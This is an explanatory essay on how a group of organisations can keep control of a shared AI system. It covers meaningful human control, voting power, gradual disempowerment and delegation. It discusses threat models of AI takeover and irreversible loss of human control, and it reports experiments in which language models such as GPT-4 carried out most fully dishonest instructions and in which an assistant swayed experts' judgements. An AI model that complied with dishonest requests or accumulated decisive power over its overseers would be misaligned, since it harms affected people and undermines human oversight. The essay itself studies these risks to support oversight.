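# Keeping human control of an AI system when several people or organisations share the decisions

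## What it means for a group to control an AI system

Shared control of an AI system means that several people or organisations together have the right to direct, correct and stop it. These people or organisations form the *oversight group*. A consortium may run a system jointly, a company may run one under conditions set by a regulator, or a group of states may own one in common. Research on such arrangements draws on the philosophy of responsibility, voting theory, computer security and the study of company boards.

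Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticise in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They start from management research on boards of directors, where control means the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. A group that receives monthly reports on an AI system but cannot change its settings has oversight but not control. According to Manheim and Homewood, the research also shows that a board cannot control, monitor and oversee all at once, so a committee responsible for an AI system may not be able to do so either.

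### Five members and one setting

In a hypothetical case, five organisations share an AI system that allocates electricity cuts during a shortage. They control it with a single setting on a scale from 0, where households bear the cuts, to 10, where industry does. The members prefer settings of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each is named here by the setting it prefers. Member 1 might be a manufacturers' federation and Member 9 a consumers' association. The further a setting is from a member's preference, the less that member likes it.

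Each of the five is a *principal*, meaning that the system acts on its behalf and takes its instructions into account. A bakery that loses power at dawn is not a principal, even though the outcome affects it. A *threshold rule* requires at least k of n members to agree before an action goes ahead, for instance three of five. The *default* is what happens if the group decides nothing. Here, the setting from the last shortage stays in force. An *override* is a human decision that replaces or cancels what the system chose or recommended. If the system moves the setting to 6 overnight and the members vote in the morning to put it back to 5, they have overridden it.

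The outcome depends on both the default and the voting threshold. Suppose the old setting is 3. Under a three-of-five rule, Members 5, 7 and 9 can raise it. Under a four-of-five rule, they need one more vote and will not get it, because Member 3 already has what it wants and Member 1 would prefer a lower number. The setting then stays at 3, although the members' preferences are the same and a majority wants a higher number.

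### Whose reasons the system follows

The control such a group hopes to have is called *meaningful human control*. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 brought it into use from 2013 on (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*). Its advocates wanted more than a human somewhere in the process. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on causes the shot but has very little control over it.

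*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential account of what control requires. It starts from an idea in the philosophy of free will, that people control their actions when the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea to machines and the people around them, and derives two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

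*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that if the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. A system can produce good results without meeting this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

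The same test separates two versions of the electricity system that look identical from outside. One takes the middle of the five preferences and the other takes their average, so both choose 5. If Member 9 moves to 6, the average falls to 4.4 and the middle stays at 5. If Member 5 moves to 6 instead, the average rises to only 5.2 and the middle rises to 6. The averaging system responds a little to every member, while the system that takes the middle responds only to Member 5, as long as that member's preference stays between those of its neighbours.

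The definition does not settle which of the two is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to humans, who may be operators, designers or legislators. They accept that people who agree on the condition can still dispute whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about whose norms count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also notes this gap, and turns to later work that orders reasons by their distance from the action. A driver's intention to brake now is a *proximal* reason, while the plan to get home safely and a society's norms are *distal* reasons. This ordering helps to distinguish a control-room engineer's reasons from those of the board above her, but not to resolve a disagreement among five board members whose reasons are equally distant. The members have to decide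 beforehand how to combine their reasons, by a vote, a formula or a ranking, and the system can then track at most the result of that procedure. That result may be a view that nobody holds, as in the example, where no member argued for 4.4.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points to a further ambiguity. A reason can be what motivates a person to act, or it can be a fact that counts in favour of the action. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has only the first kind of reason. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track the second kind. He observes that an addict also acts on what motivates her, and nobody thinks this puts her in control.

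That argument is persuasive for a single user, but in a group it has a drawback that he does not discuss. Suppose Member 1 holds out for a setting of 1 because it falsely believes that a power cut would ruin its members' furnaces. A system that tracked only good reasons would discount this vote, so somebody, or the system itself, would have to judge which votes rest on facts. Whoever judges this would hold a large part of the group's power. It is probably safer to tell the group's members about the error and let the system follow the vote they cast afterwards.

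### Who answers for what it does

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That responsibility can rest on an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. The condition isn't met if different people hold the two kinds of understanding and nobody has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

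An oversight group can end up in the same position without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose Member 7 employs the engineers, who know that the system's demand forecast fails in extreme cold, while Member 3 chairs the meetings and signs the settings. If no one tells Member 3 about the flaw and a clinic loses power in January as a result, the clinic can't trace the failure to anyone.

Voting can also leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. When all five members of a group vote for a setting that needs three votes, each can truthfully say that it would have passed without them. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which translates tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for, proposes that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. That is reasonable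 for a driver or a recruiter, but a member with one vote in five would have only a small share of the responsibility, and nothing ensures that any one person would answer for the group's decision. A group that wants to meet the tracing condition would do better to name someone to answer for the system before it starts, and to check that this person has both the technical knowledge and the duty to do so.

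People can meet both conditions and still cause a bad outcome. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, and is to blame because of that control. Five members who knowingly chose 0 would likewise control their system, even if leaving every cut to households were a bad choice.

### Attempts to measure it

No agreed test shows whether a system is under meaningful human control. Abbink and colleagues call the precise meaning of the term an open question, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that interpretations have diverged as people have tried to apply it. Scoring schemes exist, but little evidence supports their numbers. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers one that rates how well a state can understand, predict, override and audit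 a cyber weapon, and whether it has time to interrupt the weapon. Override gets the largest weight, 0.30, but the weights are illustrative, and a search found no published weights that matched the five dimensions.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful attempt. Twenty-one people without medical training played a physician in a simulated pandemic. They had to send sixteen patients to intensive care, to a ward or home, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available. They worked first alone and then, in random order, with three software agents: one that gave advice, one that handled the patients they assigned to it, and one that decided every case itself on instructions given beforehand. The experiment measured whether participants felt in control (subjective control), how many decisions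 a medical expert judged to be in line with the ethical guidelines (normative control), and whether decisions matched the values each participant had stated earlier about age, gender, marital status and profession (moral control).

Only compliance with the guidelines differed clearly between the designs. Overall, 54 per cent of decisions complied. The share was highest when human and agent divided the patients, and the fully autonomous agent did no better than people working alone. The measure of moral control stayed near zero in every condition, which the researchers suspect was due to how they elicited values. Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the designs, even though in one of them they made no decisions about individual patients. With about twenty participants, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result is still a reason not to rely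 on asking the members of an oversight group whether they feel in control. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that compliance is also a flawed measure, because a system can follow the guidelines by coincidence, with no human steering it.

A newer study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation silently failed and would have hit a motorcyclist unless they intervened. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. George and colleagues note that governments, regulators, manufacturers and drivers may all share control over a car, but they study only the driver. The triage experiment also had one human in charge, so we can't yet use either method to judge whether a system responds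 to five principals who disagree.

### Three ways to lose shared control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control more plainly, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Applied to groups, this definition exposes the assumption in tracking that a group has arrived at reasons for the system to follow. Chin and colleagues count a body that cannot "come together" to choose goals as having lost control completely. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that one party may be in control of a situation while another has lost it. An oversight group can therefore lose control of its system in three ways.

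Shared control can end in *deadlock*, where no proposal gets the agreement the rule requires. For example, a shortage begins with the setting at 3, and four of the five members must agree to change it. Three want to raise it and two refuse, so the system keeps cutting supply under the old setting, although the weather and the hospitals' needs have changed.

Control can pass from the group to the system. Suppose five members are tired of quarrelling, so they let the system propose a setting for each shortage. They approve each proposal within a minute because no one has time to check the forecast. After a year, all five still sign, but a change in what any of them thinks would no longer change the setting.

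One party can *capture* the system by gaining control of it at the expense of the others entitled to share it. For example, Member 1, which runs the data centre that hosts the system, enters a setting of 1 during a storm and locks the others out. The other four can still vote, but their votes no longer affect the system.

A captured system can still satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. It responds to human reasons, though they are Member 1's, and Member 1 may understand it perfectly and accept the blame. The two conditions reveal the capture only if the group has already decided whose reasons are relevant and which members can together settle a question as a decisive coalition.

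Giving one member the final say ends deadlock, but it also lets anyone who bribes, hacks or replaces that member control the system. Requiring keys from several members reduces that risk but makes deadlock more likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes software that runs only after several users have entered their passwords, and adds that such sharing has little benefit if the holders shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless. If each of five members independently withholds their key one time in ten, a system that needs all five keys runs only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), against 90 per cent with a single keyholder.

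Letting the system break ties ends deadlock without explicitly favouring any member, but it means the system decides whenever the members are tied. Members who could not agree on a setting may also be unable to agree to reverse the one the system chose.

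## Finding out who actually decides

A founding agreement can give five organisations equal votes and still leave one of them, or the system, in charge of most of the important decisions. To check for this, an oversight group can list every decision that affects the system and work out which sets of members can settle each one. A set is a *decisive coalition* if its members, when they agree, get their way whatever the others want. It is *minimal* if it needs every one of its members to be decisive. When the electricity group decides by three votes out of five, Members 1, 3 and 5 form a minimal coalition. If Member 7 joined them, the coalition would still be decisive but not minimal, since any one of the four could leave without changing the result. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, so the group has ten minimal coalitions.

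Blocking a change can take a different number of votes from approving it. When a change needs k of n votes, n − k + 1 members can block it, so under a four-of-five rule two members are enough. The map should therefore record who can block each decision as well as who can approve it.

The written rules are only a starting point. For each decision, the group should also ask who could carry it out if everyone else objected. This may be whoever holds a password, employs the engineers or drafts the proposals.

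### Choices made before the system runs

Many of the decisions that belong on the list are made long before the first vote on a setting. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify the points in developing a machine-learning system where the people affected could have a say. The first is the decision whether to build the system for this purpose at all. The later ones are the collection and selection of training data, the labels that annotators attach to the data, the type of model, and the objective that training optimises. They write that a small number of people currently make many of these choices centrally.

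For the electricity group, the map might look like this:

| Decision | Written rule | Who can settle it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system should allocate power cuts | All five members | All five together |
| Which outage records the forecast learns from | None | Member 7, whose engineers select them |
| Which users the data label as critical | None | An outside contractor |
| Whether the system follows the average or the middle preference | Four of five | Any four members |
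| The setting during a shortage | Three of five | Any three members |
| Taking the system offline | Three of five | Member 1, which runs the data centre |

Only three of the six decisions work as the members probably imagine. If Member 7's engineers leave out the records of rural outages, the forecast may underestimate rural demand, and the members will choose a setting based on a wrong forecast. A clinic the contractor has not labelled critical could lose power at any setting.

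A committee can't vote on every technical detail. Bachmann and colleagues concede that model architecture is usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, but people can still have views on its consequences, such as how well the system's choices can be explained or how much energy it uses. The committee members could vote on those properties and leave the technical details to engineers. Bachmann and colleagues also want to count the general public among the stakeholders, which would give the bakery from the first section a voice even though it is not a principal. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't propose or test particular procedures for collecting these views.

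### Three metrics and three pathways

A map drawn once gives no warning of gradual change. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to compare maps over time. The two work at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They add AI systems to the deciding groups and track three metrics:

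- the distribution of decisive coalitions, which can be read as which sets of members can settle which decisions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, in particular how many of their members are human

In the electricity group, all ten minimal coalitions consist of three humans, and every member belongs to six of them.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI reduces human agency, and each would affect these numbers differently. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose two of the five members drop out because the system now does their delegates' work, and any two of the remaining three can decide. There are then three minimal coalitions of two members, where before there were ten of three. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who is in the coalitions.

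The third pathway is *agenda control*, where the system influences which options reach the members. If it offers them only settings 6 and 8, members 1, 3 and 5 will vote for 6, although a majority would have preferred 5 to 6. The vote still has its ten all-human minimal coalitions, so a map of the vote alone would show no change. To show the system's influence, the group can add "which settings reach the vote" to the map as a separate decision, which the system makes alone.

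### What two AI seats change

An AI system could gain a vote without anyone deciding to make it a member. *Proxy voting*, in which members hand their votes to a representative, already exists, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models generative AI as the representative and studies how people strategically reveal their preferences to it. A member might therefore misrepresent its preferences to its proxy, and the other members could not easily tell whose view a vote expressed.

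In the simplest case to calculate, the group openly creates two AI seats and requires four votes out of seven. There are now 35 minimal coalitions of four. Five are all human, 20 contain one AI and 10 contain both. Any four humans who agree can still settle everything, but three humans, who used to be enough, now need a fourth human or an AI to vote with them.

These counts treat the two AI seats as independent. If both run the same model on the same information, they will probably vote the same way and so act as one voter with two votes. The *Banzhaf index* measures how this changes each voter's power. It counts how many of the possible combinations of yes and no votes make each voter *pivotal*, meaning that the result would change if that voter switched. A voter's index is its count divided by the total for all voters. *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (2021) traces the idea to Lionel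 Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965, and lists rivals such as the Shapley-Shubik index.

With five humans and one AI pair, the pair is pivotal when two or three humans vote yes, because its two votes then bring the total to at least four. There are 10 ways to choose two humans from five and 10 ways to choose three, which makes 20 cases. A human is pivotal when the other votes add up to exactly three. This happens when three of the other four humans vote yes and the pair votes no (4 cases), or when the pair and only one other human vote yes (4 cases), so each human is pivotal in 8 cases. The total is 20 + 5 × 8 = 60, so the AI pair has 20/60, or one third, of the power with two sevenths of the seats.

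| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | AI share of power | How often one human is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, three votes needed | 10 | 10 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Two independent AI seats added, four votes needed | 35 | 5 | 2/7 | 31.25% |
| The two AI seats vote together | 15 | 5 | 1/3 | 25% |
| They vote together, and at least three humans must agree | 15 | 5 | 1/6 | 31.25% |

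Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as critical infrastructure. The last row applies this by requiring three human votes, which halves the AI pair's share and leaves the pair with exactly as much power as one human member. The AI pair now needs three human allies instead of two. The number of minimal coalitions and the number without an AI stay the same, so a group that tracked only how many coalitions included an AI would not notice the improvement.

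Seats and votes can be a poor guide to power, even without AI. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits this observation to Shapley and Shubik in 1954, and notes that a slight change in the weights can make some voters irrelevant. Suppose three companies hold 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the votes in a consortium that needs 51 per cent to act. The largest company can act with either of the other two, but they cannot act without it, so the company with 49 per cent has no more power than the company with 1 per cent. If one percentage point then moves from the second company to the first, the first can decide everything alone.

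### What a power index leaves out

The standard Banzhaf index assumes that each member votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends it to unequal probabilities and to teams whose votes are correlated. The extension suits seats held by AI systems that agree often but not always, provided someone has recorded enough votes to estimate how often they agree.

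When members have known preferences, their actual influence can be very different from the index. Suppose the five humans keep their preferences of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, both AI seats prefer 6, and the members can propose new settings until none can win four votes against the current one. The two AI seats and the members who prefer 7 and 9 can raise the setting from 5 to 6, and no four members would then vote to change it. The AI seats can get any setting they both prefer from 3 to 7 in this way, even though their combined power on the index is only a third. If they prefer a setting below 3 or above 7, the humans can outvote them. If both AI seats preferred 5, the result would be the same as without them.

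The index describes what the voting rule makes possible before anyone knows what the members want, so it is useful when a group is drafting its rules. Once the system is running, it is better to look at how the members actually vote and what would have happened without the AI seats.

Group size is a lesser problem when computing power indices. A ten-member board voting yes or no has only 1,024 combinations of votes, which an ordinary computer can list immediately. Computing time matters more for a federation with dozens of members. Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, put the threshold lower. They say the computation takes considerable time for groups of about ten or more, and they train neural networks to estimate the indices faster.

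### Influence that no vote records

Even when only humans vote, they may still be following the system. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested how far this can go with experienced data analysts, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax. Fifty analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Without telling the analysts, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options for each choice and had the assistant argue for it without distorting the data.

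The analysts chose the assistant's option in 86 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected if its arguments had no effect. Some analysts had stated a preference before hearing the arguments, and they switched in 60 per cent of cases when the assistant favoured the other option and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 52 per cent still thought that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's. The assistant did have less influence on that recommendation, which the researchers thought was because the recommendation was more closely linked to the numerical results. The analysts worked alone, and a committee whose members argue with each other might be harder to sway, or might all be swayed in the same direction.

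In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux names three trends to watch: how often people override the system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the system's authority is.

If the electricity group's override rate falls to 2 of 50 proposals, the system may have learned what the members want, or the members may have stopped checking. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on assistance that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance left them less able to spot even obvious mistakes when the system later made them. The override rate might therefore stay low after the system gets worse. A later section discusses whether overrides improve decisions.

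The farm experiment suggests a better measure. Before seeing the system's proposal, each member could write down the setting they would choose. The group could then count how often members move towards the proposal when it differs from their choice, and compare this with how often they change their choice when the proposal matches it. A large gap shows that the proposals influence members, but not that the influence is bad, because a good forecast should change some minds.

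Nobody can check a demand forecast in a minute, so the time available limits scrutiny. But more time is only weak evidence of scrutiny, since a proposal can sit unread in an inbox for a week. Faster work isn't necessarily careless either. Eleven analysts chose to work without the assistant and took a median of 90 minutes. Those who used it took a median of 65, and a smaller share of them made serious errors. But the eleven also had less experience on average, so we can't tell from this comparison how the assistant affected speed or accuracy.

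The scope of the system's authority is the easiest of the three to observe but the hardest to count. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, so a system that does more on its own may have a user who knows exactly what to ask for. These are Anthropic's own data on individual users, and no comparable figures for committees seem to exist.

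In the electricity group, the members might vote once on the setting while the system chooses a thousand times which street to cut off next. The system then makes nearly all the decisions, but whether it makes the most important ones depends on whom you ask. A clinic on the next street, for example, would consider the order of cuts important. The group should therefore record how many decisions of each type there are, what each type can do to people, and whether the members could reverse it in time.

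### Whether lost control can be regained

In the RAND model, Moon and Boudreaux formally define the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. They treat reaching it as irreversible and propose that groups monitor how far they are from it.

The number of minimal coalitions is informative only if we also know who is in them. By itself, the definition includes too much and also leaves out cases that should worry us. If five people decide everything unanimously, the only minimal coalition is all five, and it is decisive for everything. The group may deadlock, but it has not lost control to a machine. If three different AI systems settled every question by two votes out of three, there would be three minimal coalitions, so by the definition the end state would not have arrived, yet no human would have any say.

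We can only partly determine from the mathematics whether the end state is irreversible. If an AI system is decisive for all choices, it also decides the choice of voting rule, so the humans can't vote themselves back into power. They might still be able to cut the electricity to the data centre or go back to allocating power by telephone, but we can't tell that from the coalitions.

RAND's interview gives three reasons why people might not regain control. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason is close to the formal definition, as long as nobody can act outside the rules. The other two are claims about people and institutions that need separate evidence.

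*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) builds one of these claims into its equations. Its model links people's capability to how much they delegate, and assumes that learning requires existing capability and practice, and that people forget what they do not use. In the model, with settings calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, dependence on AI can become irreversible beyond a threshold. This result depends on the assumptions being right, but a committee can reduce forgetting by practising.

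*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses one quantity for how much influence people have at a given time and another for the probability that they will preserve or restore it. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and will never have a realistic way to recover it, so temporary delegation does not qualify. An oversight group could make the same distinction by recording on its map who decides today and, in a separate entry, how the members would take the decision back.

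The electricity group can test that second entry. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberating. The group might run one day each winter without the system, with its own staff forecasting demand and the members choosing the setting. If nobody remembered how to prepare the forecast, the group would find out while it could still switch the system back on.

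### Agency audits

RAND wants to turn the model into *agency audits*, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as existing tests assess whether it could help with a cyberattack. In June 2026 Boudreaux said this work was still under way, and a search in October found no published audit. Bachmann and colleagues say only that their framework may lead to metrics for audits.

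A model's power in a group is also hard to audit before release, because it depends on the group's rules. Tests for cyberattacks face this difficulty less, since the ability to write malicious code depends largely on the model. The same model has no vote in a committee that uses it to check arithmetic, and a third of the power in one that gives it two of its seven seats. Auditors could measure in advance how strongly a model sways the people it advises, as the farm experiment did. But the coalitions can only be counted in the group that uses the model, and must be recounted whenever the group changes its members, its rules or the system's tasks.

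## Deciding what to hand over to the system

*Delegation* means handing a class of decisions to the system, with or without limits and an end date. It makes most sense when a decision can't wait for a vote, or when similar cases need the same treatment every time. It can also help when several people would otherwise give conflicting orders. Conflicting orders led two aircraft to collide over the German town of Überlingen in 2002.

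### Two crews, one controller and one warning system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was directing both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

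- **21:34:42** TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic.
- **21:34:49** The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
- **21:34:56** TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots are already starting down, and the Boeing's pilots follow about two seconds later.
- **21:34:59** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down.
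- **21:35:03** The controller repeats his instruction and the Tupolev's crew confirms it.
- **21:35:19** The Boeing's crew reports to Zurich that it is descending on TCAS advice.
- **21:35:24** TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot mentions it again.
- **21:35:32** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed instead. The Boeing would have stayed level if both had followed only the controller, although his instruction to the Tupolev came too late to guarantee the required separation.

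Besides the crew's actions, the investigators faulted the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, they wrote that the design of TCAS requires a crew to follow its instruction to climb or descend, even against the controller's instructions. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, says that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that TCAS takes priority.

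People don't always follow a written rule. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

The electricity group could face a similar problem when a power station fails. If Member 1's engineers reconnect a factory while Member 9's reconnect a housing estate, the two together may overload a grid that could have supplied either one. A system deciding alone might choose badly, but it would not reconnect both.

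TCAS is well suited to delegation because it has features that many other systems lack. The crews had 36 seconds between its first instruction and the collision, so they had no time to discuss it. The task is also narrow, and the pilots return to their normal work once the danger has passed. These reasons would not justify letting a system decide which neighbourhoods should lose power all winter.

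### How the instruction changes what people ask for

A group that delegates still has to tell the system what to do, and the way its members do this may affect how they behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people privately watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or gave a machine instructions in one of three ways.

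| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose the example data that would train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. A dial lets them profit from a lie without stating it explicitly.

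In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the dice game, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. The main difference was that machines complied more often. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release on the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of fully dishonest instructions and humans 42 per cent. In a game about declaring income for tax, GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent and humans 26 per cent.

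The researchers also tried adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls helped more than a general reminder about fairness, and it worked best at the end of the user's instructions. Even then, some models cheated. The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer models may refuse more often. The results in the table don't depend on any language model, because they concern what people asked for.

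These participants acted alone and for a few cents. In a committee, one honest member might object, or everyone might feel less responsible because nobody in particular chose the goal. Suppose the electricity group tells its system to keep complaints low. The system may then cut off people who rarely complain, such as the very old, although no member voted for that. If the members instead write a rule that no home may lose power for more than two hours, they have to say what they are willing to do to people. Rules can't cover every situation, so a group may still have to set a goal, but it should then at least add specific prohibitions.

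### How small delegations add up

Suppose the electricity group is pleased with its first delegation and every quarter hands over 10 per cent of the decisions it still makes. After two years, it makes 43 per cent of its original decisions (0.9⁸), and after five years 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). Each step may be sensible, and none transfers more than a tenth of the decisions the group made at the start. This calculation treats all decisions as equally important.

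*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work to function. A government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to look after its workers. It would have less reason if most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies.

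A company that checks every decision loses business to competitors that let AI decide faster, so even managers who would prefer to keep control give it up. Companies that give up control can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

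People might also lose influence before AI systems work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority but have lost the expertise to challenge a decision. Neither paper shows how fast this is happening.

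The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax it. The few people running the leading states and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them, and could coordinate fairly easily. On this view, power would become concentrated in a few hands, but humans would not lose it altogether unless the AI systems were *misaligned*, meaning that they did not do what their users wanted. The author guesses that complete disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

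Kulveit replies that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the money is spent. AI systems that work for a ministry or a company might likewise serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. The comparison is only partly convincing, because British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution. But who is right makes little difference to an oversight group, because shared control also ends if one member takes control.

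The same critic questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people. A commenter in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares an AI that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, rather than a sedan chair, which carries them. The comparison works well for one user, but five members who correct the system in different directions would first need to agree on what it should do.

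The critic also expects people to respond to problems as they emerge. Jedlička (2026) similarly says in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and conflict. Such resistance would change the results considerably. If the electricity group became warier and halved its rate of delegation every year, from 10 per cent a quarter to 5, then 2.5 and so on, it would still make 45 per cent of its original decisions after five years.

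But people resist only if they notice a problem, and each quarter's delegation looks as harmless as the last. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors mostly accepts a detailed set of objections and says the topic matters partly because gradual disempowerment could make an AI takeover more likely. Nobody has measured a rate like the 10 per cent in the example, so a group can't use the argument to work out how much time it has. But it can count its own delegations, as well as tracking who can settle each decision, which RAND's researchers propose.

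### Terms for each class of decision

People often delegate without losing control, because they keep ways to change the goals and the rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. An oversight group can do this by setting separate terms for each class of decision. For the electricity group, they might look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Limits | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to disconnect when a power station fails | System | Listed sites only, for at most 15 minutes | One year |
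| The order in which streets lose power | System | Two hours per street, none with a clinic | Every summer |
| The setting from 0 to 10 | Members, with the system's advice | Not delegated | Not delegated |
| Which users count as critical | Members | Not delegated | Not delegated |

**Reversibility.** Decisions that the group can undo are safer to delegate. If the system wrongly cuts power to an office for ten minutes, someone can reconnect it, but if it cuts power to a ventilator for that long, the patient may die. Reversibility can't be the only test. Pilots follow TCAS, an automated collision-avoidance system, without discussion because a mid-air collision is irreversible. When a decision is both urgent and irreversible, the group can delegate it but should define the task narrowly and rehearse it.

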